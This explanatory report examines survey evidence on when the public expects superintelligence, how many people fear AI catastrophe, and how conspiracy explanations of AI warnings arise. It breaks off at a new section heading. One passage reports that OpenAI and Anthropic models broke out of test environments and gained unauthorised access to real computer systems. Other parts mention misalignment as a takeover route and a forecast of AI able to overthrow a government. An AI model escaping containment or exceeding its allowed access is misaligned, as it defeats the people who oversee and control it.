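# Public beliefs about imminent superintelligence and the spread of conspiracy explanations on social media

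## Superintelligence, hype and conspiracy theories: what the words mean

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many people expect it within years, and many fear it. On social media, this expectation appears alongside claims that somebody is hiding the truth: that superintelligence already exists, that somebody staged the warnings about it, or that a powerful group has planned the outcome. Surveys, experiments and studies of posts give some evidence on who believes what, but interpreting it requires distinguishing between these beliefs.

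A warning from September 2026 shows how easily superintelligence, hype and conspiracy theories get mixed up in public debate. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the platform X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders took the warning as honest and promised a bill to pause AI development. Sceptics have long seen such warnings as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful. Coxon anticipated this objection and wrote that his post was no "marketing stunt". He told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before his company shares would have become his, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.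 Others see a plot, including President Donald Trump, who called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, as the management scholar Benjamin Dow recounts in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026).

### The machine and the talk about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Researchers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify as either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard for superintelligence than most people do, because the system must outperform large organisations of humans and not just the best individual. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and scores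 AI against that standard on ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

Survey answers about advanced AI change with the definition used. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Forecasts have moved a good deal since 2023, so the dates are old, but the gap between them still illustrates the effect of the definition. Even with the definition fixed, framing the question differently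 moved the estimates by ten to fifteen years. Two polls about "AGI" or "superintelligence" may therefore disagree even if public opinion has not changed.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend. It is the main way people fear AI could take over, and it could happen without anyone intending harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

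Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. It can be sincere, and it doesn't require secrecy. Calling Coxon's warning hype therefore means accusing him of overstatement, and whether he is overstating depends on the evidence about AI. Calling it a psyop is a different accusation. The word is short for "psychological operation", and online it means a news story that somebody staged to manipulate the public. A reader can also be tired of hype and still take a warning at face value. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport, who had been arguing against hype in the AI debate, described statements by Hubinger and a colleague as "stunning" because employees of a company were saying in public that they might be building a weapon of mass destruction.

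### What makes an explanation a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret plot of powerful people with harmful aims. Dow uses this definition, and it's close to the one most psychologists use, but scholars have never agreed on a standard. *How conspiracy theories are defined* (Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo, 2026) collected 107 definitions from peer-reviewed publications and coded what each one required. Secrecy appears in 72 percent of them, power in 41 percent and malevolence in 36 percent. The definition above requires all three, so it is stricter than most. It excludes, for instance, the benign version of the Turkish "deep state", in which people have imagined a hidden network that protects political order.

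For AI, the most important dispute about the definition is whether a conspiracy theory must be false. In *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship*, Trauthig, Martin and colleagues (2025) define conspiracy theories as false claims about secret groups, and use "conspiracy" when the group really did what is claimed. *Some problems with particularism* instead applies the label to theories that conflict with the relevant authorities, so a theory can lose it. By that definition, the allegation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) spied on Americans on a large scale may once have been a conspiracy theory but no longer is. Most scholars use neither criterion, and only 9 percent of the definitions that Nefes and colleagues collected include poor evidence or faulty reasoning.

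There is a practical reason to side with the majority. If "conspiracy theory" means "false", nobody can properly use the term before investigating, but in practice people use it and skip the investigation. Dentith (2022) makes this argument in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, citing plots that did happen: the Moscow show trials, whose verdicts were fixed in advance; the US Atomic Energy Commission's cover-up in the 1950s of the harm from radioactive fallout; and the Iran-Contra scandal in the 1980s. People who ignored such stories because of the label made a mistake. AI companies are rich, secretive and racing one another, so it would be odd to rule out in advance that any of them conceals something.

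Dow gives two signs of a bad conspiracy theory. Its believers will consider no other explanation, and they treat contrary evidence as further proof of the plot. His example starts from a reasonable worry that AI will destroy jobs. Some people then conclude that companies build AI *in order to* destroy jobs, so that citizens will depend on a basic income from the state. They no longer consider profit, rivalry or scientific curiosity as motives, although any of these would explain the same investment.

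Coxon's forgone shares are a good test of the second mark. Someone who suspected an advertisement should suspect it a little less after learning that he gave up money. If they reply instead that a clever campaign would include a sacrifice, they have stopped letting the evidence count. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) point out in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* that the structure of conspiracy theories encourages this kind of reply, because if the plotters spread disinformation to cover their tracks, anyone who debunks the theory may be part of the plot.

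Philosophers have identified other warning signs. Dentith discusses theories that persist for years without gaining positive evidence, and theories that repackage an older, discredited story. Another sign is that nobody has exposed the supposed plot, even though doing so would carry little risk and bring a large reward. This last sign is relevant to the AI companies, whose researchers resign in public and reach an audience of 100 million overnight. A theory is less plausible if it requires thousands of such people to keep a secret. The signs justify only what Dentith calls weak suspicion, which is a reason to spend one's limited time on other claims first. They don't show that a theory is false. Evidence may be missing because the plotters are good at hiding it, a possibility that comforts believers but also gives everyone else a reason to have somebody check.

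### Why such theories appeal

The usual psychological account attributes conspiracy belief to three needs: to understand what is going on, to feel secure and in control, and to belong and think well of oneself and one's group. Douglas and colleagues set out this account in a 2017 review, calling the needs epistemic, existential and social, and Dow applies it to AI. For the epistemic need, they report stronger conspiracy belief when uncertainty distresses people, and when an event is very large and the ordinary explanation feels too small for it. For the existential need, experimenters raised conspiracy belief by making people feel unable to control outcomes, and lowered it by affirming their sense of control. For the social need, socially excluded people and those on the losing side in politics endorse more conspiracy theories.

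*Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants. The correlation with conspiracy belief was .14 for epistemic motives and .16 for each of the other two kinds, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Squared, these correlations mean that each kind of motive accounts for roughly 2 to 3 percent of the differences in belief between people. The links were weaker in experiments, which test cause better. So the account has support, but it is little help in predicting what a particular person will believe.

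Conspiracy mentality is a person's general readiness to explain events by secret plots. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, and *Conspiracy Mentality* describes it as a relatively stable trait. It is distinct from belief in a particular theory, since someone may score high without having heard of any AI plot, or score low and still believe in one.

AI bears on all three needs: understanding, control and belonging. It is hard to understand where the technology is going when experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. On control, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press that about eight in ten US adults call it extremely or very important that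 the government keep AI under human control. A Minnesota truck driver they interviewed could already picture self-driving trucks on his interstate around the clock. The link to belonging is looser. Work gives people standing as well as wages, so a threat to jobs threatens both, and Trauthig and colleagues argue that making and sharing conspiracy theories online can itself offer community to people who feel pushed aside. It is doubtful that conspiracy theories satisfy these needs, since exposure to them left people feeling less in control in the experiments that Douglas and colleagues reviewed.

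This account explains why a theory appeals to people, but it doesn't show whether the theory is true, so it isn't a reason to dismiss one. A frightened person can be right about what frightens them, and the officials and executives who deny a plot have needs of their own.

### Near, dangerous, plotted

The public argument includes three claims: that superintelligence is near, that it is dangerous, and that a secret plot explains the news about it. These claims are logically independent, and people hold them in most combinations.

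A person can believe that superintelligence is near without believing that it is dangerous or that there is a plot. An enthusiast may expect it by 2030 and look forward to it, and Genewein and colleagues cite several recent books that describe an AI utopia at length. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Quinnipiac University Poll, found that in September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and a person can share that concern while expecting no such threat for fifty years. Somebody who thinks that chatbots are a fad and that the companies secretly stage the alarm to fleece investors believes in a conspiracy, but doesn't believe that superintelligence is near or dangerous. The basic-income theory doesn't require superintelligence either, only an AI good enough to take people's jobs.

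Coxon holds the first two claims but not the third. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. This accuses them of concealment, but not of a joint plan or a harmful aim. It therefore isn't a conspiracy theory in the sense above, though a hurried reader could infer one from it.

How much a reader believes such a claim depends partly on institutional trust, the confidence that a company, government, university or similar body is competent and honest. A person can believe an institution has one of these qualities but not the other. For example, one person may think Anthropic is honest about the danger but unable to contain it, while another thinks it can contain the danger but is lying about it.

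### What a survey can tell

Most evidence about public belief comes from surveys, and their reliability depends heavily on how the pollster found the respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, for example from a list of home addresses, which makes it possible to calculate the sampling error. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who often signed up online for small rewards. The pollster then weights their answers, counting some people more than others so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting can only correct for traits with known population figures, and there are none for distrust or hours spent on X, the traits most important to get right here.

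The margin of error is how far a random sample's result is likely to be from the true figure by chance. For a share *p* among *n* people, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the range within that margin of the result includes the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. If that figure had come from 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin would be 3 points either way; for a subgroup of 250, it would be 6. Weighting usually widens the margin. The margin doesn't include errors from other sources, such as a slanted question or people refusing to answer, and for an opt-in panel it assumes that weighting has made the sample representative.

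Rare beliefs are hard to measure in surveys, because some respondents click without reading. Suppose 2 percent of people believe that a finished superintelligence is hidden in a laboratory, and 6 percent of respondents tick yes or no at random. The survey will show about 5 percent believers, and more than half of them will have answered at random.

Finally, hearing a claim is different from believing it. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within a day or so, and a view means that the post appeared on a screen. Asking survey respondents whether they have heard a claim measures its reach. Asking whether they think it is true comes closer to measuring belief, though people who first encountered the claim in the question will answer too. Asking people whether a post changed their minds doesn't help much. In one experiment that Douglas and colleagues describe, conspiracy material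 persuaded participants, who then wrongly recalled that they had held those views all along.

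## Surveys of when the public expects superintelligence

Poll results for when the public expects human-level or superhuman AI range from two years away to never. Most of this variation seems to come from how pollsters ask the question, because some of the largest gaps are between surveys taken only a year or two apart.

### Surveys that give early dates

Americans were already giving early dates in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report by the research centre GovAI, covers a survey of 2,000 Americans. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task, which is roughly AGI. The median respondent gave it a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. GovAI also fitted a curve to each person's three answers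 and averaged the curves, which gave even odds by 2026. The same method had given 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016.

The researchers' definition was stricter, requiring machines to be better than all humans at all tasks, but GovAI doubted that this could explain a 35-year gap. In a July 2017 pilot, it had asked workers on the website Mechanical Turk about AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", and they gave a median chance of 44 percent within ten years. In the main survey, respondents with computer science or engineering degrees also expected an early arrival, giving a median chance of 50 percent by 2028. Still, a median of 54 percent may partly reflect that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

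*AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports even earlier predictions, made in 2023. Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and its possible sentience, asked a sample weighted to represent US adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. The institute left the terms undefined to learn how people understood them. Researchers often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that many respondents were guessing from the sound of the words.

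The most widely quoted figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

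Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines expert-level AI as autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks" and superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The second definition is close to that of superintelligence above. The question was "When do you think the following will be developed?" The eight possible answers were that it already exists, five time ranges (the first two ended at two and five years, and the last began at 20), that it will never happen, and "not sure".

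Before answering, respondents had also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That statement was likely to encourage early predictions, but it seems to have persuaded few people. Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The firm reached people by text message and through an online panel, and says it selected all of them at random. But if the panel was opt-in, as most online panels are, the stated margin of error of 2.2 points is probably too small.

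Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters on the subject again in late September 2026, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the poll's main results, which concern opposition and control. Those results don't show whether the expected date has changed since 2025.

Some pollsters ask about a later date. The research company Public First (2024) found that 47 percent of UK residents thought AI could be as intelligent as a human before 2040, down from 49 percent a year earlier. Among Americans, the figure was 55 percent, compared with 56 percent the previous year. These results look much later than the Future of Life Institute's, but the question sets a lower bar, human-level intelligence. Other polls give no date. YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial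 intelligence (AI) will* (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people", so those who expect this in 2030 and those who expect it in 2300 can both answer "very likely".

### Surveys that give late dates

The best sample comes from Sweden, and its results are very different. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited 4,046 randomly chosen adults to take a web or paper survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. They first asked whether AI would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs" as well as people can, then asked those who said yes when it would happen. They asked the same two questions about superintelligent machines beyond human control.

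About 72 percent of the Swedish respondents said that AI would never do all jobs as well as humans, and 66 percent said that uncontrollable superintelligence would never come. About 13 percent expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans within ten years, and just under 10 percent expected uncontrollable superintelligence in that time. Only 3 percent expected uncontrollable superintelligence within five years, compared with the 49 percent of Americans who expected superhuman AI that soon. Three in four of the invited Swedes didn't answer, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest, but the two groups would have to differ to an extraordinary degree to close the 46-point gap.

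More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34 percent) than expected AI to do every job (28 percent). This is probably because the second question asked about "all" jobs, which some people consider harder for AI than superintelligence, since a machine could out-think everyone and still be unable to mend a roof. AI researchers made a similar distinction when they forecast 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made their respondents more sceptical.

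In a Forecasting Research Institute panel, the public again expected slower AI progress than AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date given for a 50 percent chance of this was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

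The two surveys' results appear to contradict each other. The Future of Life Institute's description of expert-level AI included writing sophisticated software for critical infrastructure, which takes people far longer than eight hours. Anyone who expects AI to do that by late 2027 should also expect it to do the eight-hour tasks by then. So either the two groups of respondents hold very different beliefs, or similar people answer differently when the question changes.

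### Why the public looks impatient in one survey and slow in another

Defining the terms seems to affect people's estimates less than one might expect. In 2023, the Sentience Institute gave no definitions and found median estimates of two years until AGI and five until superintelligence. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave long definitions and found almost exactly the same intervals for expert-level and superhuman AI, so the expected dates had moved back by about two years. Respondents seem to be expressing a general sense that such AI is coming soon more than forecasting a particular year.

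Answer options have a stronger claim. Suppose that 100 people answer a question about superintelligence. Ten expect it in about four years, ten in about eight and twenty in about thirty. The other sixty have no idea and spread themselves evenly over whatever six options they see. Here is what happens if the pollster changes only the options:

| Short scale | People | Long scale | People |
|---|---|---|---|
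| Already exists | 10 | Within 10 years | 30 |
| 1–2 years | 10 | 11–25 years | 10 |
| 3–5 years | 20 | 26–50 years | 30 |
| 6–10 years | 20 | 51–75 years | 10 |
| 11–20 years | 10 | 76–100 years | 10 |
| More than 20 years | 30 | More than 100 years | 10 |

If people guess evenly across the options, the median answer is "6–10 years" on the short scale and "26–50 years" on the long scale, even though nobody has changed their mind. Real people don't guess this evenly, but those without a view tend to treat the options as a hint about what a sensible answer is.

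Three of the eight answer options in the Future of Life Institute's survey were within five years, so a person choosing at random would pick one of them 37.5 percent of the time. For superhuman AI, 49 percent of respondents chose one of them. Random guessing can't explain all of that, but it could have inflated the figure a good deal.

The placement of "never" also matters. The Swedish survey asked everyone to choose between "will" and "will not" before it asked about dates, so doubtful people could answer "will not" at the start. The American question began with "when", which implies that the event will happen, and put "never" near the end of the list. The result also depends on whether analysts count the "never" answers. The Swedish median for uncontrollable superintelligence is "never" if they are included and 11–15 years among only the people who gave a date.

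Some changes in question format matter much less. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public when AI would have experiences of its own. People gave either probabilities for fixed dates or dates for fixed probabilities, and the answers didn't differ significantly between the two versions. This is some evidence that the public's late date for software tasks wasn't due to the panel asking for a date with even odds. However, both versions let people answer in numbers, and neither tested a list of options.

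Survey answers probably depend most on which event people are asked to predict, and people can apply the word "intelligence" loosely. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person. A third said better, 29 percent said worse and 25 percent said about the same. AI did best on questions that need factual knowledge, where 44 percent rated it above humans and 18 percent below. On creativity, 25 percent rated it above humans and 37 percent below. The belief that AI already thinks better than the average person may help explain why many people expect it to surpass experts soon.

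An eight-hour software task is harder to picture. Most people have never done one, and seeing a chatbot answer a question in seconds doesn't show them how it would handle a day's programming. The panel's figures suggest that the public had little basis for its forecasts. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 percent success, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three hours, a doubling in eight months. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half further doublings, but the public's median date for eight hours was 2037. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, but nobody with a consistent view of progress would give both. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes, already above the public's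 forecast for the end of the year.

Sponsors could influence the results through the wording of questions, but sponsorship doesn't explain the differences well, since GovAI, a research centre with no stake in a high number, also found early dates. Differences between samples are harder to rule out. Swedes may simply be more sceptical than Americans, and people who work through a forecasting questionnaire may think harder than those who tap through a poll on their phones. None of these surveys put both kinds of question to the same people, which would be an easy way to settle the matter. For now, the best explanation is that most people have a loose sense that AI is moving fast but no particular date in mind, so they take one from the question. This fits a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, in which a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

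### How far the public now differs from experts

In 2018, public and expert forecasts were decades apart. Experts' forecasts have since become much earlier. In the surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was initially more cautious than the AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that most of the panel's experts did not expect AI to reach superintelligence by 2030.

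By spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Combining these figures gives roughly a 40 percent overall chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the chance reaches 50 percent between those years. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, beat nine in ten human professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

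Some well-known forecasters now give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast on 10 November 2026 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be superintelligence as this report uses the term.

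The AI Futures Project's forecasting record this year is a reason to keep the error bars wide. In spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's estimate in November. Since the model was so wrong within three months, it may be wrong again, possibly in the other direction.

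Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought the two together on a podcast in late November. They disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so much that progress explodes without more computer chips. Erdil thinks this has a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Yet they agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that a serious plan is needed even at the lower one.

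Others are also near Kokotajlo's end of the range. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The general press has covered such forecasts, for example in Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), on the technology news site Nextgov. But people who publish forecasts of superintelligence aren't a random sample of experts, and even Mowshowitz's round-up of these revisions, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), has a section on the many sceptics.

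The public's expectation that superintelligence will arrive soon therefore no longer clearly differs from expert opinion. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the median American expected superhuman AI around late 2030. That is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast, close to Patel's, and well before those of Erdil and the spring panel, although Erdil and the panel were forecasting different milestones. The experts now disagree with one another by more than the typical American disagrees with many of them. The comparison is rough, since the American poll is a year old and the panel answered before METR's November estimate.

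Most of the convergence came from changes in the experts' views. Public First's results barely changed from one year to the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, but by only 0.07 among the public. The Swedish public differs from the experts in the opposite direction. In 2024, two-thirds of Swedes said that uncontrollable superintelligence would never come, and even more said that AI would never do every job as well as a human, while the median expert on the panel puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%.

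## Surveys of how many people fear catastrophe

Polls on whether people fear that AI will end humanity vary about as much as polls on when superintelligence will arrive. Four American polls from the year to September 2026 gave figures ranging from 27 to 73 percent. The Argument, an online magazine, found 27 percent in its own poll, which it reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Yahoo and YouGov found 53 percent, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the statements they put to people. Public First found 63 percent in a poll for Politico, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes. Quinnipiac University found 73 percent in its September poll.

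| Poll | Date | Sample | Whom the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | People who think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | People who think it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | People who see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
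| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | People very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

News reports give the Politico result as both 63 percent and "two-thirds". The exact figure is 63 percent, made up of 17 percent of respondents who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate. Goddard (2026) quotes the same total from Politico in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. "Two-thirds" rounds the result up by more than the poll's 2.2-point margin of error.

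Later articles also described the result in stronger terms. Politico's second article changed the "moderate" risk to a "real possibility", and Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified. In the spring, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult U.S. citizens pick any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent picked "cautious" while 23 percent picked "scared". That survey came five months before Coxon's warning, so more people may be scared now.

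### Why the figures run from 27 to 73 percent

Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. Respondents only had to be concerned that AI *could potentially threaten* survival, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can honestly say yes. Most people would be very concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance that their plane will crash, even though they'd expect to land safely. The 73 percent therefore includes people who think AI will probably turn out fine.

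Questions about concern do not always produce higher numbers than questions about likelihood. In April 2023, YouGov asked the same people both questions about AI ending the human race, and 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely while 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov skipped the concern question for the 10 percent who had called it impossible. When the cause was an act of God, 62 percent called it likely and 42 percent were concerned. Switching from likelihood to concern can therefore change the result, but it probably explains less of the spread in the AI polls than the soft wording does.

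The share of people who appear to fear catastrophe depends heavily on which answers are counted. Politico's 63 percent includes those who chose "moderate", a middle answer that suits people without a firm view. Without them, the figure is 37 percent. Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines the 38 percent who were "very" concerned with the 35 percent who were "somewhat" concerned. Counting only the stronger answers narrows the gap between the polls from ten points to one. Some of that is luck, since a "significant" risk and being "very concerned" aren't the same thing, but it suggests that the two polls found similar levels of concern. In the Politico poll, 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

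The Yahoo/YouGov figure has a different weakness. Respondents rated a series of statements about the future of AI, and a majority called every one of the reported statements somewhat or very likely:

| Statement | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
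| AI will become so advanced that it helps cure cancer and stop climate change | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

The second and third statements are very hard to reconcile, because the second describes AI that has become too intellectually advanced for people to control. Yet 63 percent of respondents called one likely and 61 percent the other, so at least 24 percent must have called both likely. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Others may read "somewhat likely" as "possible". Their answers would then be consistent, but the 53 percent would include people who think only that AI *might* destroy humanity.

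Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument both asked how likely AI is to end humanity, but their results still differ by 26 points. The Argument polled only registered voters, but this can't account for the gap. Even if a third of US adults were unregistered and every one of them expected extinction, the figure for all adults would rise from 27 to only 51 percent. "Destroy humanity" may describe a less severe outcome than extinction, since respondents could take it to include a ruined civilisation with survivors. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked about a still less severe outcome. Half of its respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

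Differences in deadlines don't explain the spread among the four figures, though adding a deadline would probably change them all. News stories often add "someday" or "one day" to the Yahoo/YouGov result, but the poll's statement had no date, and "someday" sets no limit. YouGov's April 2023 poll suggests how a deadline affects answers. It asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and 18 percent thought this at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 51 percent within a thousand.

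Some of the differences could also be real changes in opinion. The Argument polled in early summer, before OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments, while Politico polled within days of Coxon's resignation. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth", which helps separate changes in opinion from differences in wording. In April 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 percent that November, according to YouGov (2023), and 36 percent in a late 2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June, according to YouGov (2025). The smaller surveys each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller changes could be noise. Over those two years the figure stayed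 within a ten-point range, less than a quarter of the gap between The Argument's figure and Quinnipiac's, so most of that gap must come from the questions.

YouGov first asked the question in this series after two others, one about AI overtaking human intelligence and one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media objected that these had primed respondents. About a week later, YouGov asked a new sample without the two earlier questions, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and got 46 percent again.

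### What people are afraid of

People can fear that AI will end humanity without fearing superintelligence. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61 percent thought AI would never surpass human intelligence and 53 percent thought it would destroy humanity, so at least 14 percent thought both likely. These beliefs can be consistent, because a fairly stupid system could do terrible damage if somebody gave it control of weapons or used it to make them. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The second concern corresponds to misalignment, the danger that Coxon and Hubinger were warning about.

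People also don't seem to expect rapid progress. In its spring survey, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work, now and ten years from now. For scientific research, 26 percent said AI is already better than people and 28 percent said it will be in a decade. For translation, the figure fell slightly, from 47 to 45 percent. Anyone who expected superintelligence by 2030 should have answered the question about ten years from now very differently. The people who expect superintelligence soon, those who fear extinction and those who see little progress ahead are each a large share of the public, so these groups must overlap a good deal.

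AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of the end of humanity in YouGov's April 2023 poll of Americans. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and as many about world war, with 53 percent concerned about a pandemic and 52 percent about climate change. Fewer were concerned about an asteroid (37 percent) or an alien invasion (25 percent). When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war and 34 percent chose climate change.

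A quarter of the public will tell a pollster that they are concerned about an alien invasion wiping out the human race, so some part of any poll figure on fear of extinction reflects a willingness to worry when asked. YouGov found direct evidence of this. Early in the survey, before it had mentioned any particular cause, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. If people had answered consistently, the first figure would have been at least as high as the second, because extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction. Naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine, and every poll about AI and extinction names AI as the cause.

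### Fear without priority

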